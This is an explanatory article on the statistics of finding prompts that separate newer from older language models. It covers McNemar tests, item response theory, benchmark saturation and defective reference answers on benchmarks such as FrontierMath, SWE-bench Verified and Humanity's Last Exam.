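# Finding prompts that tell frontier language models apart

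## What it means for a prompt to separate two models

A large language model is a program that takes a written request, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Developers replace their models every few months and usually claim that the new one is more capable. Evaluators check this claim by asking both models the same questions and grading the answers. An item is one question or task together with its reference answer or grading rule. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items, and a model's accuracy is the share of them it gets right.

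To compare two models, an evaluator needs discriminating prompts. The newer model is reliably more likely to succeed on these prompts than the older one, and somebody can grade the answers. Most items don't help with the comparison because both models answer correctly or both fail. On many established benchmarks, the newest models now answer nearly everything correctly.

### Four outcomes

A prompt put once to each of two models has four possible outcomes. Take an imaginary test of 500 prompts:

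| | Older model right | Older model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model right | 425 | 35 | 460 |
| Newer model wrong | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

On 500 prompts, the older model scores 88% and the newer one 92%. The four-point gain comes from the 50 discordant prompts, which one model got right and the other got wrong. The newer model got 35 of these right and the older model got 15, a difference of 20 out of 500. A single prompt drawn at random would therefore show the improvement only 7% of the time.

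Real updates regularly produce items that only the older model solves, like the 15 in the example. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied these "negative flips" in small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Across five updates within a model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each newer model failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved. In one school arithmetic problem they cite, a teacher has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. Its successor Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, gave $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

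### Testing whether the split is luck

In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for whether two equally good models could plausibly have produced a split like 35 to 15. If the models are equally good, each discordant item is a fair coin toss. McNemar's statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two discordant counts, so here it is 20² / 50 = 8.0. The exact p-value is the probability that 50 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15 in either direction, which is about 0.007. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

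The calculation does not use the 450 items on which the models agree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting damage from changes that make a model cheaper to run. It proves that deleting every item on which two models agree leaves the signal-to-noise ratio of the comparison unchanged. A gain of 4 points over 500 prompts is therefore the same evidence as a gain of 40 points over the 50 on which the models disagree. Running and grading the other 450 costs money, but the evaluator needs them to state either model's accuracy.

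Suppose the test had only 100 prompts in the same proportions: 85 that both models get right, 5 that both get wrong, 7 that only the newer model gets right and 3 that only the older one does. The accuracies are still 88% and 92%, but the statistic falls to 1.6 and the exact p-value rises to about 0.34, which is too high to conclude that the models differ in accuracy.

The exact test is conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test over 9,595 scenarios and recommended a "mid-p" variant, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed. This variant had more power than the exact test and never exceeded the intended 5% rate of false alarms. On the imaginary data it gives about 0.005 for the large test and 0.23 for the small one, so the small test is not significant under either version. With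 five or fewer discordant items, the exact test cannot reach 0.05 even if every item favours the newer model.

A small test can still separate two models if one of them wins most of the prompts on which they differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a teaching example in which two methods agree on 11 of 20 problems and split the other nine 8 to 1, for an exact p-value of about 0.04. Those 20 problems are stronger evidence than the hundred prompts above, which is the statistical reason for wanting discriminating prompts.

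The test depends on both models having answered the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between the models' scores on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so taking the difference cancels the variation they share. In the 500-prompt example, the four-point gain from 88% to 92% has a standard error of 1.4 points when calculated this way, compared with 1.9 points if the scores are treated as coming from two independent sets of questions.

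The imaginary counts are also close to real ones. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference is about as large as that of one model's own score. The standard error of the older model's score here would be 1.45 points.

### From single outcomes to probabilities

The same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next, because a model draws its words from a probability distribution. The discussion so far has ignored this variation and treated each model as having one fixed answer per prompt. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next word, does not remove the variation entirely.

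*Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a clear case of one model giving two different answers to the same prompt about a circle and two tangent lines, even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. The answers match for 1,523 characters and then diverge mid-sentence, with one reaching the correct 180 degrees and the other 120. They diverged because the computer had processed the prompt alongside different batches of other requests, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore the rounding in the last decimal place. This small difference changed which of two nearly tied words the model chose.

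It is better to give each model a success probability on each prompt, p_new for the newer model and p_old for the older one. If the runs are independent, the chance that only the newer model succeeds is p_new × (1 − p_old), and the chance that only the older one does is p_old × (1 − p_new). The difference between these chances is p_new − p_old.

Suppose the newer model solves a prompt 90% of the time and the older one 30%. This is an excellent discriminating prompt, but if each model is run once, only the newer one will succeed in just 63% of cases. Both will succeed in 27%, both will fail in 7%, and only the older one will succeed in 3%. Now suppose both models solve a prompt half the time. They will disagree in half of all paired runs, even though the prompt does not separate them. A discriminating prompt is one that the models have different probabilities of solving. A discordant item,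 where one model succeeds and the other fails in a single run of each, can arise by chance without any such difference, especially when prompts are chosen by their results.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to measure how often single runs mislead. He asked two pairs of old and new models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and called a change reliable if it exceeded an estimate of the measurement noise. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%. A single run of each model at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it showed were not reliable.

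Those two percentages call for some caution because Cacioli used one noise estimate for all questions and, for the Llama pair, counted a shift of two answers in ten as reliable. A question with a true success rate of one half under both versions would show a shift at least that large about half the time. As a check, he also shuffled the version labels at random. For Llama, the number of questions that improved and the number that got worse both exceeded what shuffling would normally produce. For Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number that got worse did not. The Llama questions therefore do seem to have shifted in both directions, even if the exact error rates of single runs are uncertain.

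Asking each question more than once makes a model's score less noisy. Miller splits the score on a question into an expected value plus random noise, and averaging K answers divides the variance of the noise by K. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the total variance of the benchmark score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are on the test.

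Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested, and in one of his examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot reduce.

According to Wang's figures for HumanEval, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance if one treats their scores as if they came from separate exams, and by about 8 if one compares them question by question. If one also averages over many answers, the required difference falls to between 2 and 4 points.

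### Difficulty and discrimination

An obvious way to look for discriminating prompts is to look for hard ones. That is only partly right, and item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, shows why. Its two-parameter version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The model's ability is θ (theta). The item's difficulty, b, is measured on the same scale, so a model with θ = b succeeds half the time. The item's discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how steeply P rises as θ passes b. Analysts estimate all three quantities together from a large table of right and wrong answers.

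Suppose the older model has ability 1.0 and the newer one 1.5, and consider four prompts. The last column gives the Fisher information at θ = 1.25, halfway between the models.

| Prompt | a | b | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sharp | 3 | −1 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.01 |
| Very hard, sharp | 3 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.002 |
| Well matched, blunt | 0.3 | 1.25 | 48% | 52% | 0.02 |
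| Well matched, sharp | 3 | 1.25 | 32% | 68% | 2.25 |

Only the last prompt is of much use. The blunt one is misleading because both models get it right about half the time. They therefore disagree in half of all runs, but almost evenly in each direction, so the prompt would add many discordant items and hardly any evidence.

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. It is the square of the rate at which P changes with ability, divided by the variance of the outcome. Here the rate of change is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is a²P(1 − P). It reaches its maximum of a²/4 when P is one half, which happens when θ = b. If a model is almost certain to succeed, or almost certain to fail, seeing it do so barely changes the estimate.

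*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) states that doubling a prompt's discrimination, a, quadruples the information it provides. That holds only when the prompt's difficulty matches the model's ability. When the two differ by one unit, raising a from 3 to 6 cuts the information from 0.41 to 0.09, because a steeper curve is informative over a narrower range of ability.

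Some items in real benchmarks are hard but don't discriminate between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest average discrimination in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, which were also relatively difficult. High school government and politics was among the subjects that separated models best. Difficulty estimates become unstable when discrimination is close to zero, so the difficulty ranking is less reliable than the discrimination ranking. Low discrimination can also indicate a faulty item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many low-discrimination items had wrong reference answers.

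The informative items can be a small minority. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the same formula to several safety benchmarks. On three of them, the vast majority of items gave little information about a model of medium ability, and a small share of items that separate models sharply gave most of it. On a fourth, the information was spread more evenly. An item's value also changes as models improve. When Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model gaining ability over a training run, the most informative items of one benchmark shifted from very easy ones at the start to very difficult ones at the end.

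Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that the formula puts the abler model ahead on every item. It therefore cannot represent a prompt that reliably favours the weaker model, though such prompts seem to exist. Luo and colleagues describe two models that differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761, one better at questions on the order of adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Wang adds that when answers vary a lot from run to run, a few results per item are not enough to identify the good items.

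The hardest problems are also an exception. Wang notes that if a model solves an important open problem, nobody objects that the sample size is one. But the model will most likely fail, and because that result is expected, it provides almost no information.

### An answer that somebody can grade

A gap in success probabilities is useful only if the item is gradeable, meaning that the evaluator has a procedure that dependably sorts correct responses from incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. For multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu matched the chosen option to the key. For mathematics they compared the final number, and for programming they ran the code against the benchmark's tests with a five-second limit. Even simple procedures like these involve decisions. An answer that hits the length limit breaks off before its conclusion and would count as wrong, so Sheng and Lu excluded such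 cases.

A discriminating prompt has to satisfy three conditions: the newer model usually succeeds, the older model usually fails, and the answer can be graded. A prompt can meet any two of these without meeting the third. Asking for the prime factors of 91 fails the second condition, because both models can find them without tools, though anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Asking for the factors of a thousand-digit product of two large primes fails the first, because neither model can find them without tools, though checking still takes one multiplication. A number of some length in between may separate the two models. Asking which factoring method a school should teach first fails the third condition. Even if the newer model's advice is sound and the older model's is muddled, two competent teachers could rank the answers in opposite orders, and the evaluator would have no answer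 key to settle the disagreement.

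## Why few prompts separate the newest models

Few prompts meet all three conditions, in large part because of the shape of the curve in the IRT formula. Successive models are usually close in ability, so their chances of success differ noticeably only on prompts within a narrow range of difficulty.

### The largest advantage one item can give

Let the newer model's ability exceed the older one's by a gap g, and call P_new − P_old the item's advantage. As the difficulty b varies, the advantage peaks where the two success probabilities change at the same rate, which means P_new(1 − P_new) = P_old(1 − P_old). Since the probabilities differ, this requires P_new = 1 − P_old, and that happens when b lies exactly midway between the two abilities. The newer model's chance there is 1 / (1 + exp(−ag/2)). Subtracting the older model's chance gives

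largest advantage = tanh(a × g / 4)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is nearly equal to its input for small values and levels off at 1.

With a = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the newer model succeeds on the best-placed item 56% of the time and the older one 44%, an advantage of only 12 percentage points. The table shows how quickly this advantage shrinks on easier items. "Prompts needed" is the approximate number of such prompts, each given once to each model, that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

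| Item difficulty | Advantage, a = 1 | Prompts needed, a = 1 | Advantage, a = 2 | Prompts needed, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the models | 12.4 points | 250 | 24.5 points | 62 |
| Two units easier | 5.3 points | 600 | 1.8 points | 920 |
| Four units easier | 0.9 points | 3,600 | 0.03 points | 49,000 |

Items that are too hard by the same amounts give the same figures. Doubling the discrimination to a = 2 almost doubles the newer model's advantage on the best-placed item, but an item two units away then separates the models less well than it did at a = 1. For the newer model to solve a prompt 80% of the time and the older one 20%, a × g has to reach about 2.8. With a gap of g = 0.5, that takes a discrimination of about 5.5.

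Only the product of a and g matters at the midpoint, so an evaluator can also look for a subject in which the gap is wider. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, compares models using an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from benchmark results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A set of prompts that mixed subjects would partly cancel these differences.

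Under the formula, when two models disagree on a prompt, the odds that the newer one was right are exp(a × g) to 1, or 1.65 to 1 here, whatever the prompt's difficulty. A disagreement on an easy prompt is therefore as informative as one on a midway prompt, but much rarer. The models disagree on 51% of midway prompts and on under 4% of prompts four units easier.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it remarked that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation but came out once a task was complex enough. Most casual conversation is far too easy to make either model struggle.

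### How many prompts one find takes

If a share y of prompts gives the result an evaluator wants, finding one takes 1/y prompts on average. In the imaginary test of 500 prompts, the newer model alone succeeded on 7%, so finding one such prompt takes about 14.3 tries on average. Both models must answer each prompt, which makes about 29 answers to run and grade, and the grading is expensive if a person has to do it. An evaluator who tries 14 prompts still has a 36% chance of finding none, and needs 42 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

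In practice, the share of prompts that separate two models can be higher when the models are further apart. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to test coding agents on fewer tasks. Part of their data came from six runs on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified. The runs used OpenHands, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code, with models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. For any two runs, an average of 21% of the issues were solved in only one, usually the one with the newer model.

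These gains were concentrated among the hardest tasks. Ayyad and colleagues drew sets of 250 issues at nine difficulty levels, defined by the share of each set that the earliest run had solved. On the hardest sets, where that run had solved 10%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 42%.

The pattern follows partly from how the levels were defined. A newer model cannot gain on an issue that the older one already solved, and the older model had failed 225 issues in the hardest sets but only 25 in the easiest. Because one run defined the levels, the older model might have solved some of those failed issues on a second try. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 42% of the 250 hardest issues, or 105. The earliest run had solved only 25 of the 250, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have solved at least 80 that the earliest run had failed.

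The published figures allow a rough estimate of the yield. On each later run, success rates rose by 5 to 6 percentage points from one difficulty level to the next. Combined with the 42%, this implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 37% of the issues that the earliest run failed and about 91% of those it solved. By this estimate, the newer model alone solved roughly 86 of the 500 issues, and the older model alone solved roughly 23. Counting only the 86 as finds, the yield is 17%, or about one issue in six. The two runs together used 704 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), or about 8 million per find.

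### How many existing items still separate models

The arithmetic matters more because many benchmark questions, at least those about images, are far below the models' level. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from five companies, ranging from lightweight to flagship, on 23,250 questions from 18 widely used vision-language benchmarks. On 49.7% of the questions, the models' average accuracy exceeded 90%. All 12 models failed another 695 questions, about 3%, some of which turned out to be defective. The remaining 47% include nearly all the questions that could separate these models.

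Even that figure probably overstates how many questions separate two leading models. A question can have an average accuracy of 80% because the small models miss it, while both leading models get it right every time. The threshold can also exclude questions that do separate models. If eleven models always answer correctly and the twelfth never does, the average is 92%, and the question counts as saturated even though it separates one model from the rest.

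The share of saturated questions also varies widely by benchmark. Yuan and colleagues first removed questions that models could answer without seeing the image, then discarded the saturated ones. CountBench, which tests counting, lost 74.1% of its remaining questions in the second step. MME-SCI, a set of science problems, lost 1.0%, and ZeroBench lost none. A question can remain after this step because models disagree on it or because they all fail it.

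After a further check for defects, 7,262 questions remained. Scores on these questions put 27 models in almost the same order as scores on the full pool (rank correlation 0.98), so the other 69% had added very little to the ranking. Yuan and colleagues also report that discrimination between models rose by 78%, measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the scores divided by their mean. Removing easy questions lowers the mean, so part of that rise would have occurred even if the spread had stayed the same.

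In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are lower, they call the benchmark stagnated, since better models might still spread out the scores.

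The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its number of items, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For example, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88% on 500 items, their formula uses about 22 items and gives a saturation index of 0.82, which is high. Using all 500 items gives an index of 0.01, which is low. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, only 18%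 of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although the rank correlation with the original order was 0.92. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. A few of these, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated models after long exposure. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age could still explain the difference. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Whether models chose from listed options or wrote their own answers did not matter either.

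A benchmark's age and a small number of items predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap in scores. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this difference was not statistically significant.

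### How quickly a test stops separating models

Older tests could separate models for years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces the history of MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise.

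FrontierMath Tier 4 went through the same cycle in 14 months. Its mathematics problems can each take a specialist several days, and a program checks the answers. When the test launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated.

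The test did separate models between those dates, but only by a few problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, one through OpenAI's web application and one through Epoch's usual software. Together the runs solved eight different problems, so four were solved in only one run, even though the model was the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* later reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48, or 31%, against a previous best of 19%.

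The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public. The 97.6% score therefore means 40 of the 41 private problems were solved. The corrections explain at most a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

With 41 problems, the revised test can no longer rank the best models. A table that the software company Vellum reproduced from OpenAI's announcement gives 87.8%, or 36 problems, for both Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra solved 40. If it solved everything that Fable 5.1 solved, the two models differ on only four problems, and the exact p-value is 0.125. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems that Fable 5.1 missed and missed one that Fable 5.1 solved, which gives a p-value of 0.22. Neither result is statistically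 significant. The test can still distinguish GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5, which solved 30 problems, because the p-value is below 0.01 however their solved problems overlap.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 neared the maximum even faster. This benchmark places a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently the model learns to solve them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%.

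That score depended on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models, which rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The ARC Prize figures that commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November show a similar difference for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

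| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The same update raised the score by 7.6 points on the standard setup but by only 0.1 points on the adapted one, where the score was already near its maximum. Comparing the new model's adapted score with the old model's standard score would show a gain of 37 points, nearly all of it due to the setup. The setup can also reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score but below its adapted one. To attribute a difference to the models, an evaluator has to keep the surrounding software, tools and limits the same, and even then the result may apply only to that setup.

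### Tests without enough hard tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and reports the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but Timothy B. Lee points out that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

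The interval is wide because estimating where a model's success rate drops below half requires tasks that it usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours. A model this strong would score near the maximum on an ordinary test, but here the upper bound became almost arbitrary. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

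Opus 4.6's interval includes the estimate of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. That alone does not show that the two models might be equal, because comparing them task by task would cancel much of the uncertainty. However, the suite cannot measure the size of the improvement.

Adding long tasks helps, but it is expensive. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which considerably narrowed the intervals for recent models. But METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month.

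The choice of curve and tasks also affects the estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered Opus 4.6's estimate by 40%, mainly because the model had scored very well on one group of public research tasks. METR thought those high scores were legitimate.

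Human completion time is also an imperfect guide to which tasks will separate models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to METR's 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Once a model can do the 3-minute tasks, it will soon be able to do the 30-minute ones too, so a suite with many tasks in that range separates models only within a narrow band of ability.

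*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so counting useful designs would give every model the same score, zero.

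Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found the same problem in mathematics. They gave five AI systems 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. Solving two open problems is remarkable, but a difference of 2 to 0 is too small to reliably separate Astra from any of the others (exact p-value 0.5). Akhtar and colleagues' formula would give this benchmark an index of about 0.78, in the same "high saturation" category as tests that the models have almost completely solved.

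## Wrong answer keys among the hardest questions

An evaluator who needs more hard prompts can use the questions that the best models still get wrong on existing benchmarks. But many of these questions have a wrong reference answer, are ambiguous, or leave out a necessary assumption, so the grader can mark a correct response wrong.

### Why defects collect among the failures

Suppose that a share e of a benchmark's items is defective, that the grader marks every answer to them wrong, and that a model fails a share f of the sound items. Then

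defective share of the model's failures = e / (e + (1 − e)f)

In a 500-question test with 50 defective questions, e is 10%. A model that fails half of the 450 sound questions has 225 real failures, and the 50 defective questions make up 18% of its 275 wrong marks. A better model that fails 10% of the sound questions has 45 real failures, so the defective questions make up 53% of its 95 wrong marks. For a model that fails only 2% of the sound questions, the share is 50 out of 59, or 85%. The table also gives this share for other defect rates.

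| Sound items the model fails | 3% of items defective | 10% defective | 30% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 18% | 46% |
| 10% | 24% | 53% | 81% |
| 2% | 61% | 85% | 96% |

This happens even if hard questions are no more likely to be defective than easy ones. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers, where it corrected 123 of the 300 problems and removed five, and 38% in the hardest tier.

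Selecting questions that a model fails repeatedly raises the defective share further. A model that fails 10% of sound questions on one try might fail only 4% of them five times in a row. If 10% of all questions are defective, the defective share of the selected questions then rises from 53% to 74%. The formula overstates this share when models get credit for some defective questions, either by luck or because they have seen the answers.

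### What reviewers found among the failures

To create the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 software issues, with three engineers checking each, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 issues that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each issue, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

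The most common problem, found in 49 tasks, was a test that rejects working code over details missing from the task description. One test imports a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that names the function something else fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

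Those 82 issues are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other issue and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the maximum a model could reach honestly. The review did not cover the other 362 issues, which may also contain faults.

Physicists found a higher defect rate in their own subject. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, studied six physics benchmarks with a team led from Yale University. They gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On four of the benchmarks, physics doctoral students then reviewed the questions on which the grader had rejected every one of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. They put each case into one of three categories:

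- **Benchmark error:** the question or the reference answer is defective.
- **Grader error:** the question and reference are sound and the model is right, but the grader marks it wrong.
- **Model error:** the question and reference are sound and the model is wrong.

| Question set | Failures reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
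| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The first three sets draw on existing exercises and exams or are of similar difficulty. Of their 152 apparent failures, 148 came from benchmark or grader errors, including 91 from the grader. In one PHYBench problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth, of weight P, rests on top. The model gave the tension as P/(3√6), and the reference answer is (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the grading program compares how the expressions are written, so it scored the answer zero.

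HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. The main problem here was errors in the questions and reference answers. The 86 defective questions made up 43% of the text-only set but accounted for 88% of the failures. The answer to one question should be the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and the reference answer is −√2. A cosine never exceeds 1, so neither quantity can be negative and the ratio can't be either. The question's author had the right algebra but made a mistake in the last step, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

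The defect rate is lower among image questions. Yuan and colleagues confirmed defects in 27.8% of the 695 image questions that all 12 of their models failed. The other 500 or so were apparently sound. The questions a strong model fails are mostly defective only when it can answer most of the sound ones.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, whether or not models had failed them. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times to see whether they reached the reference answer. The team accepted 668 items unchanged. For the faulty items, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs, and a final reviewer chose between their proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The team could not resolve the remaining 689.

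The revised group includes items where only the explanation was faulty, so more than 668 of the answers were right. A faulty explanation does not affect a model's score. Most models gained 7 to 10 points on the full text-only set, and about 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had changed. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items were roughly a quarter of the set.

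Some of the revisions depend on how the question is read. One item is about a technique in which one model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. The question is how often the second accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because rounding differs between the two computations on a real machine. The revisers changed it to exactly 1. This is right if the question is about the algorithm, but an engineer might reasonably give the original answer.

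### How much of the rise in physics scores is real

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues dropped defective questions instead of repairing them. But they had reviewed only questions that the model failed, and dropping those raises the score whether or not they are defective.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 sound questions correctly, and reviewers wrongly mark 30% of the questions they review as defective. If they review only the 50 failures, they drop 15, and the score rises to 50 out of 85, or 59%. If they review all 100 questions, they drop 15 that the model got right and 15 that it got wrong, and the score stays at 50%.

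On HLE-Physics, the entire rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score came from having fewer questions. The model attempted each question four times. Before the review, the grader accepted 382 of 808 answers (47%). When the team ran the model again after the review, the grader accepted 365 of 464 (79%). If the model had got none of the dropped questions right in the first run, removing them would have raised its first score to 82%, slightly above its score in the second run.

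The higher score is therefore only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model, and a third review decided between them. Another 14 questions had only one reviewer. If all 27 questions were sound and the model had failed every attempt at them, its corrected score would be about 64%. So the original 47.3% was probably much too low, but the size of the correction is uncertain. The reviewers also saw an AI-written assessment of each case, which may have influenced them.

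CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives better evidence because experts reviewed all of it. They found defects in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Dropping one question could have raised it to at most 62.2%, so nearly all of the rise must come from the repairs, apart from chance variation between runs. A repair that states a missing assumption gives the model more information, but without that information several answers may be defensible.

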